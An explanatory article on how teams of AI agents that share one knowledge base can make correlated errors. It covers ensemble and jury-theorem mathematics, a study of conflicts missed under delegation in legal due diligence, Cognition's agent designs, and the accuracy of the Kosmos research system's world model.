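# Consistency and correlated error when many AI agents share one knowledge base

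## Why agents are given one knowledge base, and why independent errors matter

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a file or running code. The program carries out the action, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. A team of agents divides one job among several such programs, usually with a role for each. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent in Anthropic's coding tool assigns work to other agents, which research, debug and build in parallel.

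Developers use teams of agents because a single language model can take in only so much text at once, and every step takes time. Splitting the job gets round both limits but creates new problems. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) explains that each agent works from its own partial view of the task, so agents may act on old information, produce conflicting results or overwrite one another's work.

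Agents are often given a shared knowledge base (also called a shared store or shared memory) to keep them from contradicting each other, that is, from asserting or acting on statements that cannot both be true. This is a collection of statements that several agents read from and, in most designs, write to. A world model is a shared knowledge base that describes the current state of things, which the agents use to plan and interpret their work. But any false statement in a shared knowledge base also reaches every agent that reads it. The agents would then agree whether or not the statement were true, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

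### One office policy, three versions

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office that has updated its approval policy. Three agents have to answer a question about it. Agent A reads the current policy document and reports the new rule. Agent B has seen only an outdated note and reports the old rule. Agent C cites a third party's report, which looks more trustworthy than it is because it is recent. If each agent acts on its own answer, one request follows the new rule and the next follows the old one.

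The three could vote, but Zhou and colleagues point out that a vote leaves no record of which claim lost or why, so the three would have to settle the dispute again at the next question about approvals. Their system writes each claim into a shared store along with its evidence, date and status (proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded). When two claims conflict, the one with stronger evidence becomes current and the other stays visible. They tested the system on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a test set in which sources contradict one another, and it picked the right answer 97% of the time. The best of voting, debate and an AI judge scored 61%, and a single agent reading all the evidence scored 63%.

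That is a large gain on a small test, and it depends on the right answer being somewhere in the evidence. If the official policy document were out of date, the store would confirm the wrong rule based on the best evidence available, and all three agents would follow it. Many stores use cruder methods. According to *MemTX* (2026), existing memory systems settle competing writes by keeping the latest one or by asking a language model to judge. If the store keeps the latest write, Agent C's report could become the policy for every agent.

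### Matching copies, compatible statements and truth

The word "consistency" causes some confusion here. In distributed systems (many computers working on one task), Mieczkowski and colleagues use it to mean the degree to which different machines see a coherent view of shared data despite simultaneous updates and delays, so the concern is whether every machine has the same, current copy. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of consistency the most pressing open problem for the memory of agent teams.

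Agents that share files still have trouble coordinating their work. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents coding jobs of twenty subtasks each. In one experiment the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own. The teams that chose their own edited the same file at the same time and silently lost each other's changes, rewrote files that a teammate had already finished, and started subtasks whose prerequisites did not exist yet. Their median number of failed tests was 19, against 4 for the teams with assigned work. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, against 1.36 times for the teams with assigned work. The teams differed in who allocated the work, so the result is evidence for coordination in general rather than for a shared store in particular.

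Agents that all read the same up-to-date store are perfectly consistent in this sense, but they can still contradict each other if the store contains both the old approval rule and the new one. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) accordingly lists spreading stale entries and leaving contradictions unresolved as separate failures, alongside leaking entries to agents without permission and losing track of where an entry came from.

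A consistent store can still be wrong. If someone deletes the new rule and keeps the old one, every copy matches and no two entries clash, but the whole team is wrong. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several components fail together from one cause. For a team of agents, the version that matters most is the shared blind spot, an error that every agent makes or accepts, so none reports it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes how corrupt or stale entries spread from one agent to another through their shared store.

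Designers can choose whether agents share a knowledge base, but existing software limits their options. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, finds that current frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can read. To compare these options, we need to know how useful separate agents are, a question that research from thirty years ago partly answers.

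### What an average gains from disagreement

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied ensembles, which are groups of predictors whose outputs someone averages. They started from the remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one of them, and turned it into an exact equation for numerical predictions:

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members

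Error here means squared distance from the true value, and spread (their term is "ambiguity") means the average squared distance of the members from their own mean. The proof starts from the fact that a member's signed distance from the truth is its signed distance from the group's mean plus the mean's signed distance from the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the members, the cross term vanishes because signed distances from a mean sum to zero. This leaves the equation above with its terms in a different order.

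Suppose three agents estimate how many days a delivery will take, and the true figure is 10. They answer 8, 11 and 14. Their squared errors are 4, 1 and 16, which average 7. Their mean answer is 11, and their squared distances from it are 9, 0 and 9, which average 6. The mean is one day off, so its squared error is 1, which equals the average squared error minus the average squared distance from the mean (7 − 6).

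Now suppose the three agents agree because one of them wrote its figure into a shared store and the others copied it. If that figure is equally likely to be any of the three, the members' expected error is still 7. Their spread is zero, so the team's error is also 7, and the team loses everything it gained from averaging. Forcing agreement does harm when it doesn't improve the members' figures. It would have been harmless here if the agents had stored the mean, 11, because that would have improved each member's figure.

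The equation also shows why disagreement is a useful warning. We can measure the spread without knowing the correct answers. The error of the average cannot fall below zero, so the members' average error is always at least as large as their spread. If a team disagrees widely, some of its members must therefore be making large errors. But low disagreement need not imply low error, as Krogh and Vedelsby note.

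Increasing disagreement can, however, leave each member with less information. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five identical networks on different subsets of 200 examples, holding back 40 from each. The networks disagreed more, but each had fewer examples to learn from, and the ensemble did about as well as one whose members had all 200. In other set-ups, the ensemble sometimes did better and sometimes worse. The same trade-off applies to agents that each see a different part of the evidence, since their errors differ more but each has less to work from.

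### How many votes a team is worth

Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged, so the natural way to combine them across agents is a majority vote. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software vendor Lyzr, calculates that if five agents each err 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority errs only about 0.1% of the time. The paper assumes independence because each run uses a different random seed and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's output), though it also analyses what happens when the assumption fails. Different random seeds may well keep agents from making the same careless slips, but they don't correct a false entry that all five agents have read.

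Correlated errors are errors that fall on the same questions more often than chance would produce. A correlation r of 0 means that one agent's mistake is no guide to another's, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. Shared sources are one cause, and questions that are hard for everybody are another. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would be as informative as a given set of correlated ones. For k votes in which every pair has the same correlation r, it is

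k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of the share of right votes. If each of k independent votes is right with probability p, that share varies from question to question with variance p(1 − p)/k. When the votes correlate, each pair has a covariance of r × p(1 − p), which raises the variance to p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The number of independent votes with the same variance is k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

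With a correlation of r = 0.25, nine votes count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.25) = 3 independent votes. A hundred votes count as 3.9, and no number of votes counts as more than 1/r, which is 4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation higher than 0.25 among AI judges. Kohli credits the formula to a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish.

*Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) shows the reason for the ceiling by splitting each agent's error into a part common to all agents and a part specific to that agent. The common part's share of the total variance is r. Averaging over k agents divides the variance of the agent-specific parts by k but leaves the common part unchanged. Giving more weight to the more reliable agents does not reduce the common part either.

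*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes the effect of averaging errors and does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. A majority vote is wrong only when most members of a team fail at once, and two teams with the same pairwise correlation can differ in how often that happens. To estimate the accuracy of a vote, one has to model where the correlation comes from.

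### Many jurors, one body of evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) examines correlated errors that come from shared evidence. It starts from the jury theorem of Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician. If every juror has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the jurors err independently, then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List found this hard to believe. The wind might blow an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and adding jurors who see the same evidence would not correct the error.

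They argue that Condorcet's independence assumption is stronger than people notice. It holds if each additional juror brings a new and independent item of evidence about the facts. But jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence, as do the members of many expert panels. The facts shape that evidence, and the evidence shapes all the votes. If an observer who knows that the defendant is guilty sees ten jurors in a row vote "not guilty", the observer will conclude that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help predict the eleventh.

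So Dietrich and List assumed independence one step further along: jurors err independently in how they read the evidence, and each has a better than even chance of reading it as an ideal observer would. Evidence is misleading when even the ideal reading of it is wrong. Write m for the probability that the evidence is not misleading, and M for the probability that most jurors reach the ideal reading. When m is the same for guilty and innocent defendants, and the jury has an odd number of members, the chance of a correct verdict is

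m × M + (1 − m) × (1 − M)

The second term covers cases in which the evidence is misleading but most jurors misread it and so reach the truth. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches m. Adding jurors therefore brings the verdict closer to the best reading of the evidence but cannot improve on that reading. In earlier models, where jurors follow an opinion leader or a school of thought, Condorcet's conclusion still held as long as the votes were not too highly correlated. A larger jury still approached certainty in those models, only more slowly, whereas shared evidence lowers the limit to m.

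Unanimous agreement cannot make up for limited evidence. If a court convicts only when guilt is more than 95% probable, and the evidence, ideally read, supports a probability of at most 95%, then even a unanimous jury of ten million would not be enough to convict.

The theorem assumes that the evidence stays fixed as the jury grows. Courts impose this by law, but agents can often look for more evidence, and a knowledge base that collects what several agents found separately may hold a good deal of independent evidence. It therefore matters whether the entries in a knowledge base come from many sources or one.

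### Five agents, with five sources or one

In a small example, five agents answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each agent reads its source correctly 90% of the time, and each source is right 95% of the time. An agent can also be right by luck, when it misreads a wrong source, so a single agent is right with probability 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

If five agents have separate sources, their errors are independent, and when each agent is right 86% of the time, the majority is right about 97.8% of the time. If they share one source that is right 95% of the time, Dietrich and List's formula applies. Most of the five read the source correctly 99.1% of the time, so the majority is right with probability 0.95 × 0.991 + 0.05 × 0.009, or about 94.2%.

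| | Five separate sources | One shared source |
|---|---|---|
| One agent is right | 86% | 86% |
| Two given agents disagree | 24% | 18% |
| The majority of five is right | 97.8% | 94.2% |
| All five agree on a wrong answer | 0.005% | 3.0% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 99.99% | 95.0% |
| The majority is right, with nine agents | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Sharing the source doesn't change each agent's accuracy, but it removes a quarter of the disagreements and more than doubles the majority vote's error rate. The errors of two agents that share the source correlate at about 0.25, so the five votes are worth about two and a half independent votes.

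Sharing one source removes the disagreements that help expose a wrong source. When agents use separate sources, an agent whose source is wrong disagrees with any given teammate 79% of the time, compared with 21% when its source is right. When they share one source, two agents disagree 18% of the time whether the source is right or wrong, so a disagreement is evidence only that at least one of them misread it.

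The example treats misreadings as independent, but agents that run on the same model tend to misread the same questions. Suppose that all five misread the same 10% of questions. The majority is then right 89.9% of the time with separate sources and only 86% with a shared one, no better than one agent alone. Shared misreadings can be reduced by model diversity, the use of different AI models for the same task or check. Source diversity, which means giving agents evidence from separate original sources, reduces the errors that agents share because their source is wrong. On these figures model diversity helps more, because agents misread more often than sources err. But with only one source, the majority can't be right more than 95% of the time, whatever mix of models is used.

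Five documents that all copy one press release count as a single source for this purpose, and the figures in the right-hand column apply to them. The number of sources depends on lineage, the chain from a statement back to its original source. A shared store can make lineage hard to trace. For example, if one agent writes an entry and a second repeats it in its own report, a third then finds two statements that seem to confirm each other.

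There is also a good argument for sharing one source. Separate sources help only when somebody compares the agents' answers, and specialised agents often answer different questions. For example, one writes half of a program and another writes the half that has to fit it. Without a vote, an agent is right 86% of the time under either arrangement, but agents with separate sources contradict each other more. One store is also easier to check and correct than five, so it may be fairer to compare five ordinary sources with one that somebody has carefully checked and corrected.

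Suppose five agents could either share one source or use five separate sources that are each right 95% of the time. Sharing gives a more accurate majority answer only if the shared source is right more than about 98.6% of the time. Its error rate must be below roughly one in seventy, compared with one in twenty for each separate source. With nine agents and nine sources, the threshold rises to 99.7%, because a larger team loses more independent checks by sharing. Real cases seldom provide exact percentages, but the cases below test whether what the team shared was reliable enough to make up for the independent checks it replaced.

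## Teams without a common record: contradictions lost in document review

Before buying a company, a buyer usually has lawyers read its contracts, accounts and other records and list anything worrying, a process called due diligence. One warning sign is a figure that differs between documents, such as two totals for the same year's revenue. Someone who reads both documents may notice the difference, but if two people read one each, neither can notice it unless they compare what they read.

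*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often teams of AI agents miss conflicts for this reason. In these teams, a lead agent divided the documents among workers, which sent back reports. Each agent had its own context, the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. The workers could add to a shared draft of the final report but had no common record of all the figures they had read.

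### How the researchers planted and traced conflicts

Zhang and colleagues took 11 due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a public collection of long legal tasks for AI agents. In each task, agents read folders of documents and write a report on the red flags. To create a conflict, the researchers chose a number that appeared in several folders and changed it in only some of them. They planted 73 conflicts, five to seven per task, and gave the agents only the ordinary instructions. An AI judge counted a conflict as found if the report flagged the discrepancy, said that someone needed to reconcile the figures, and described the numerical difference correctly.

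The researchers compared three arrangements:

- **Single agent:** one agent read the documents and wrote the report.
- **Optional delegation:** the lead could read documents itself, create workers, or do both, and could give several workers the same documents.
- **Required delegation:** each worker read its own share of the documents, and the lead could not open any of them.

Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) did every task twice under each arrangement, with the same spending limit. This gave 438 chances to find a conflict under each arrangement.

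To find where conflicts disappeared, the researchers recorded what the agents read and sent, then searched the recordings for the two conflicting figures. They counted a pair as present at a stage only if both figures appeared there. Yu and colleagues had noted in March 2026 that nobody had formally defined consistency for the memory of agent teams or built a practical way to detect violations. The tracing method detects one kind of violation, in which the team has read a fact but the agent that needs it never receives it.

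| Share of the planted conflicts | Single agent | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Workers reported both figures | – | 12.8% | 24.4% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The final report contained both figures | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The final report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

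Teams required to delegate read more than a single agent but found fewer conflicts. Most of the loss came when workers reported to the lead. In 301 cases, the workers had collectively read both conflicting figures, but they reported both in only 106 (35.2%). The lead could not open the documents, so it had no other way to find a figure they left out.

The fall in detection is small, from 71 conflicts to 58, and the paper gives no margin of error for it. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for each GPT model but rose by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku, which read far more of the documents when it had to use workers. The loss between reading and reporting is better established because it was large for all three models.

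The single agent did poorly too. It read both figures for half of the conflicts but flagged only 16.2%, so it often failed to flag a conflict even with both figures in its context.

### One worker with both figures, or two with one each

Zhang and colleagues then split the 301 cases by which agents had read the figures, and checked how the single agent had done on the same conflicts.

| Who read the two figures under required delegation | Conflicts flagged with required delegation | Same conflicts flagged by a single agent |
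|---|---|---|
| One worker read both (111 cases) | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Different workers read them (190 cases) | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Delegation therefore helped when one worker read both figures and hurt when the figures went to different workers. Suppose one worker reads that a company's revenue was $40 million and another reads $46 million. Neither figure looks wrong alone, so a worker summarising a long folder has little reason to mention it. Workers left out at least one of the figures in 73.2% of cases where different workers had read them, compared with 50.5% where one worker had read both.

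The lead sometimes missed the conflict even when it received both figures. It flagged the conflict in its report 72.2% of the time when one worker supplied both figures, but only 17.1% of the time when they came from separate workers. The 17.1% is based on only 35 cases. Much of the gap is probably because a worker that has both figures can tell the lead that they conflict, whereas with separate reports the lead has to pick out the two numbers from everything the workers sent.

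The researchers did not assign the figures to workers at random, so the conflicts split between workers may have been harder to spot. The single agent did slightly worse on these conflicts, at 18.9% against 22.5% on the others. That difference is much smaller than the drop from 34.2% to 10.0% under required delegation, so difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cleaner test that would supply identical evidence and vary only which agents receive it.

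These results support using a common record. If workers had to enter every important figure with its source, a figure left out of their summaries would still be in the record. But the lead often missed conflicts even when it had both figures, so something also has to compare entries that describe the same quantity. Kosmos, an AI research system, is built around a record of this kind, a world model through which it coordinates about two hundred agent runs. Groups of people have similar trouble pooling facts that only some members know, a problem that comes up again in the case of Iraq's weapons.

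Every model found the most conflicts when delegation was optional, even without a common record. Claude Haiku used workers in all of its runs, and its detection rate nearly doubled, from 15.8% to 30.1%. The GPT models used workers in fewer than half of their runs, and those workers reported both figures for only one conflict in 146, so the GPT models' smaller gains must have come from something else. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting agents read overlapping documents and letting the lead check sources. Required delegation removed both at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each matters.

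The study covers only numerical conflicts in 11 legal tasks. A broader comparison of team designs suggests that omissions are a problem in other kinds of work too.

### Contradictions and omissions in other kinds of work

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four team designs. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Each design had the same computing budget.

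In the independent design, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator (a lead agent) assigned the work and checked the results. In the decentralised design, agents debated one another until they reached a consensus. A hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents.

The researchers sorted the errors into categories. A contradiction meant an agent asserted and denied the same thing about an entity, or drew a conclusion that conflicted with its own premises. Omitted context meant an agent failed to use an earlier fact that its current step required. Numerical drift meant accumulated rounding or conversion mistakes had made a figure more than 5% off.

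| Error rate | Baseline | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |

Independent teams made about as many of these errors as the baseline. Decentralised and centralised teams made fewer, and omissions fell the most. In the hybrid design, however, numerical drift rose to 26.4% as rounding errors spread. Communication also caused new errors, such as misread messages and clashes over who was doing what. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in the centralised design and 3.2% in the decentralised design, but 12.4% in the hybrid, which had the most complicated rules for exchanging messages.

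The improvement may be due as much to checking as to shared information, because the orchestrator also checked the workers' outputs and the debating agents challenged one another. The contradiction category also includes cases where an agent contradicts itself. To measure contradictions between agents, Kim and colleagues calculated how much of the text in the agents' reasoning opposed what other agents had written. The median was 2.3% in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. This does not show that the contradictions caused the failures, because hard tasks could produce both.

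The independent design is also a poor test of independent voting, because its teams did not vote. A majority vote can override one agent's mistake, but these teams passed every agent's mistakes into the final output. Their results are therefore not evidence against the calculation that five agents with separate sources outperform five with a shared one.

The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. In the April 2026 version, Kim and colleagues explain that these numbers estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, based on the text the agents produced. They are not ratios of wrong answers. Single agents failed 53.4% of tasks on average, so a team could not fail seventeen times as often. Independent teams failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times as many, and centralised teams failed 53.7%, almost the same as a single agent. The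 amplification measure also did not significantly predict success once the researchers had accounted for each team's other features, such as efficiency.

Whether a team helped depended on the task. Centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory filings while another studied the news and an orchestrator combined their findings. On the Minecraft tasks, every team design did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. One team had separate agents look up a recipe, check the inventory and craft the item, although a single agent could do the whole job in three short steps. Messages between the agents used up computation they needed for planning. Across all tasks and designs, the average effect of using a team was close to zero (−0.3%).

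### The case for giving every agent the full context

Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, drew a stronger conclusion in his June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. He argued that teams of agents in 2025 produced only fragile systems, because they spread decisions too widely and could not share context thoroughly enough (quoted in Floyd, *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*). According to Antonelli's *Context Engineering* (2025), the essay's two principles are that agents should share their full history of work, not just individual messages, and that every action carries implicit decisions, which can conflict.

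In an interview, *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan illustrates the argument with a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another makes the bird. Each has only a short instruction from the main agent, so the first might produce scenery that looks like a Mario game, while the second draws a bird from a different game. The parts would not fit together, even though both agents followed their instructions.

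Sending both agents the full conversation would help but would not be enough, because agents working at the same time cannot see each other's choices. They may pick different visual styles, call different software libraries or write the same code twice. Yan's solution was to have agents work in sequence, each with a full record of what came before. That record eventually grows too long for a model to handle, so Cognition trained a separate model to compress it. Compression can again lose important details.

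In the document review, the conflicting figures already existed and a worker could have written them down, but the style of a game's artwork does not exist until an agent chooses it, and the agent may not record the choice. A shared store can prevent conflicts over choices like this only if agents enter their decisions as well as their findings before other agents start work that depends on them.

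Yan argued from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and other developers had better results. Floyd notes that Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent coordinates several others, scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on the company's internal test. Part of this disagreement may be due to the type of work, since research agents mostly gather information, whereas coding agents change a product whose parts have to fit together. Yan noted that some coding tools let subordinate agents read code but not change it. Even these agents can return conflicting information, and the main agent then has to resolve the conflict without having seen everything they read.

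### What Cognition changed in 2026

Cognition revised its position in less than a year. In March 2026, *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) announced that a coordinating agent could divide a large task among several others, each working on its own virtual machine. The coordinator resolves conflicts and combines the results. In April, Yan published a follow-up essay, *Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working*. Cognition summarises its position as support for a narrower class of teams, in which several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded". This means several agents can investigate, advise and review, but only one line of work changes the code. Shao (2026) reported in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* that by November the company was offering agents that could oversee software projects for days or weeks.

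One arrangement Cognition now recommends depends on withholding context. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026), a summary of the April essay, describes how one agent writes code and another reviews it without seeing the instructions or the first agent's history. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of these bugs are severe, such as logic errors and security holes.

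Cognition gives two main reasons for keeping the reviewer uninformed. First, the coding agent has a long context after hours of work, and models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. Second, the reviewer has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it can question choices that the coding agent accepted because the user asked for them, such as an insecure way of storing data. If both agents had the same instructions, a mistake in those instructions could mislead both.

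Because the reviewer does not know the user's instructions, it may object to something that the user wanted for good reason. The coding agent does know them, so it decides which objections to act on. Cognition reported the bug counts itself, and the summary includes no comparison with a reviewer that had the full context. The counts therefore show that this kind of review finds bugs, but not how much the missing context contributes. Two agents that run on the same model can also share errors that come from its training. Cognition considers this risk small because it assumes that the training is good.

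Other developers also see a drawback in giving an agent too much to read. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) argues from one incident that a subordinate agent is useful mainly for the material it keeps out of the lead's context. The document review shows the risk of leaving material out, since a worker cannot always tell which details the lead will need. A searchable common record is a compromise that preserves details without putting all of them in every agent's context.

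Some disagreement between agents may be useful because it can alert a team to an error. A common record that settles every disagreement as soon as it appears could remove some of these warnings along with the confusion.

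## Kosmos: two hundred agent runs and one world model

The folders in a due-diligence task are fixed from the start, but in scientific research each finding can change what is worth looking at next, so a team of agents needs a record it can keep adding to. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, keeps this record in a world model. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos works on them for up to 12 hours before writing reports on its findings.

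Robin, an earlier system from the research lab FutureHouse, also alternated between searching the literature and analysing data. But its agents shared little context with one another, according to *Kosmos*, the technical paper on the new system (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). The company's announcement, also titled *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), adds that Robin could take only so many steps before it reached the limit on how much text its language model could process.

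### From a dataset to a report

Mitchener and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats until Kosmos judges the objective complete:

1. Kosmos runs up to ten tasks in parallel. Copies of a data analysis agent write and run code on the dataset, while copies of a literature search agent find and read papers.
2. Kosmos adds summaries of the results to the world model.
3. Kosmos queries the world model to propose the tasks for the next cycle.

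Kosmos then writes three or four reports. Each statement cites either a paper or a notebook, a file containing the code and results of an analysis.

In an average run, the analysis agent carries out 166 tasks and the literature agent 36, which comes to about twenty cycles at ten tasks per cycle. Together they execute 42,000 lines of code, 9.8 times as many as Robin, and read 1,500 papers.

One run shows how findings build on each other. The scientists asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region that Alzheimer's disease affects early, are so vulnerable in old age. Kosmos analysed mouse data and found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in these neurons than in similar ones elsewhere. A literature search identified the gene's product as a flippase, a protein that helps keep certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. Further analysis showed that the gene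 became less active with age, as did nine related genes that might have made up for the loss. Kosmos proposed that ageing neurons therefore expose a molecule that prompts the brain's immune cells to eat them.

Seven academic groups estimated that the findings from a twenty-cycle run would have taken them about six months on average. They also counted more valuable findings after twenty cycles than after five or ten. Rodriques and Hinks concede that human estimates of time saved are suspect. They add that longer runs are more likely to follow spurious correlations, and they expect a long enough run to lose value.

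### When results conflict

Accounts of what the world model contains are fairly loose. Andrew White, who designed it, says in Latent Space's interview *Automating Science* (2026) that results change the system's confidence in its hypotheses. This leads to a picture of how some process works, which suggests new experiments. Latent Space's notes on the interview compare the world model to a Git repository, which stores successive versions of code. Mitchener and colleagues do not describe the format of an entry or a rule for what happens when two entries disagree. They also give no count of contradictions, so it is unclear how many the world model prevents.

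Some Kosmos runs show how particular conflicts were resolved. In a study of solar cells, the scientists settled one in advance. Kosmos had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's performance, from raw measurements. The scientists' instructions warned it about this and told it to use the figures in a summary table wherever its own calculations differed from them, unless it could identify and demonstrate the cause. That rule removes the contradiction but makes every agent depend on the summary table.

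In a search for proteins that affect heart scarring, one analysis failed because of several data-handling problems. Kosmos switched to a different statistical method without fixing the first analysis. Mitchener and colleagues think the second result resolves the conflict, and a separate human analysis agreed with that result.

Kosmos also compared networks of neurons from several species. It used a test that was too strict and wrongly concluded that their distributions differed. Its own plot showed them falling on one curve. Mitchener and colleagues could recognise the mistake because other scientists had already analysed the same data. They do not report whether the wrong conclusion stayed in the world model.

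### How accurate the reports were

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers behind the statements. They had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves, which kept them from repeating a mistake in Kosmos's code. When an expert was unsure because a statement was unclear, the researchers clarified it and asked again.

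| Kind of statement | How the experts checked it | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same dataset | 85.5% (47 of 55) |
| Literature | Searched published work | 82.1% (23 of 28) |
| Interpretation, combining the two | Judged whether it followed from the report | 57.9% (11 of 19) |
| All statements | | 79.4% (81 of 102) |

Mitchener and colleagues give only the percentages and the total, but no other counts fit them.

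Interpretations draw together what different agents found. The experts were instructed to assume that the context supplied with each interpretation was correct, so a reasonable conclusion from a false finding would have counted as accurate. The low score of 57.9% therefore reflects faulty reasoning from the findings. It doesn't measure how many of the findings were false, so it can't be read as damage from a shared model.

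For example, Kosmos interpreted a small change in the fats of cooled mouse brains as an adaptation to cold. One type of fat made up 31.0% of the total for its class in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm, with the control group in between. The expert thought this difference was too small to support the conclusion. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, a mistake that a single agent with no world model could also make. The sample is also only 19 statements, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 77%.

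The errors in data analysis and literature review are more relevant to the risk of sharing, because summaries of this work go into the world model. In one refuted statement, the agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. It reported a very strong correlation, but the expert found a weak, nonsignificant one. Scientists could not intervene between cycles, so nobody could have corrected such a summary before Kosmos planned its next tasks.

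However, the test covered finished reports and did not measure the error rate of entries in the world model. It also did not include a version of Kosmos without a world model. Robin is a poor substitute because it was mainly a tool for developing treatments and ran far less code. The published results therefore cannot show how much of the benefit came from the world model and how much from the extra work, or what share of the errors the world model caused.

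### A mistaken summary over two cycles

This example is hypothetical, though its first error resembles the mouse mix-up. A scientist asks Kosmos how cooling protects the brain and supplies measurements of brain chemistry and body temperature from twelve mice.

In the first cycle, an analysis agent joins two tables in the wrong order, pairing each mouse's chemistry with another mouse's temperature. By chance, the scrambled data show a strong link between low temperatures and a substance X. The summary "X rises as the brain cools" goes into the world model.

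In the second cycle, three of the ten new tasks concern X. One literature agent finds papers showing that X protects cells from damage. Another finds drugs that raise the level of X. An analysis agent finds several substances in the same chemical pathway that rise and fall with X. All three summaries are true, but they would be true whether or not X rises as the brain cools. The world model now holds four entries that fit together, even though the first is false. Kosmos has also used three tasks on X that it could have used to investigate the real cause.

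The second cycle could instead expose the error. If the analysis agent went back to the original tables and joined them correctly, it might find that X isn't linked to temperature. The world model would then hold two conflicting summaries, and the outcome would depend on how Kosmos handles conflicts.

If the false statement reaches the final report, a reader can follow its citation to the notebook, find the badly joined tables and rerun the analysis. Readers can also check whether a cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. Citations are less useful if the original measurements are wrong, because a rerun would use the same measurements, and Kosmos could not fetch public datasets for comparison.

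A citation leads to the evidence for a claim, but it may not explain why Kosmos investigated that claim. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) proposes that AI systems keep a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it. In the example, this record would show that all three later tasks started from one summary, so anyone who corrected the summary would know which other entries to reconsider.

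Checking every claim in a report would take a long time. An average report presents three or four discoveries, each with about 25 claims that draw on eight or nine agent runs. That makes 75 to 100 claims, of which about 15 to 21 would be wrong at the measured error rate. Citations make each claim easier to check, but readers can't tell from them which claims are wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automated way to find out.

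### Checks with other data, and later systems

Mitchener and colleagues checked the flippase finding by giving the claim and the original dataset to the analysis agent five more times. All five runs supported the claim, but because they shared the data, the agent and the wording of the claim, their agreement is much weaker evidence than five independent tests would be. The researchers then ran the agent five times on mouse data from another research group. These runs also supported the claim, though the effect was smaller. This is stronger evidence because an error peculiar to the first dataset would be unlikely to appear in the second.

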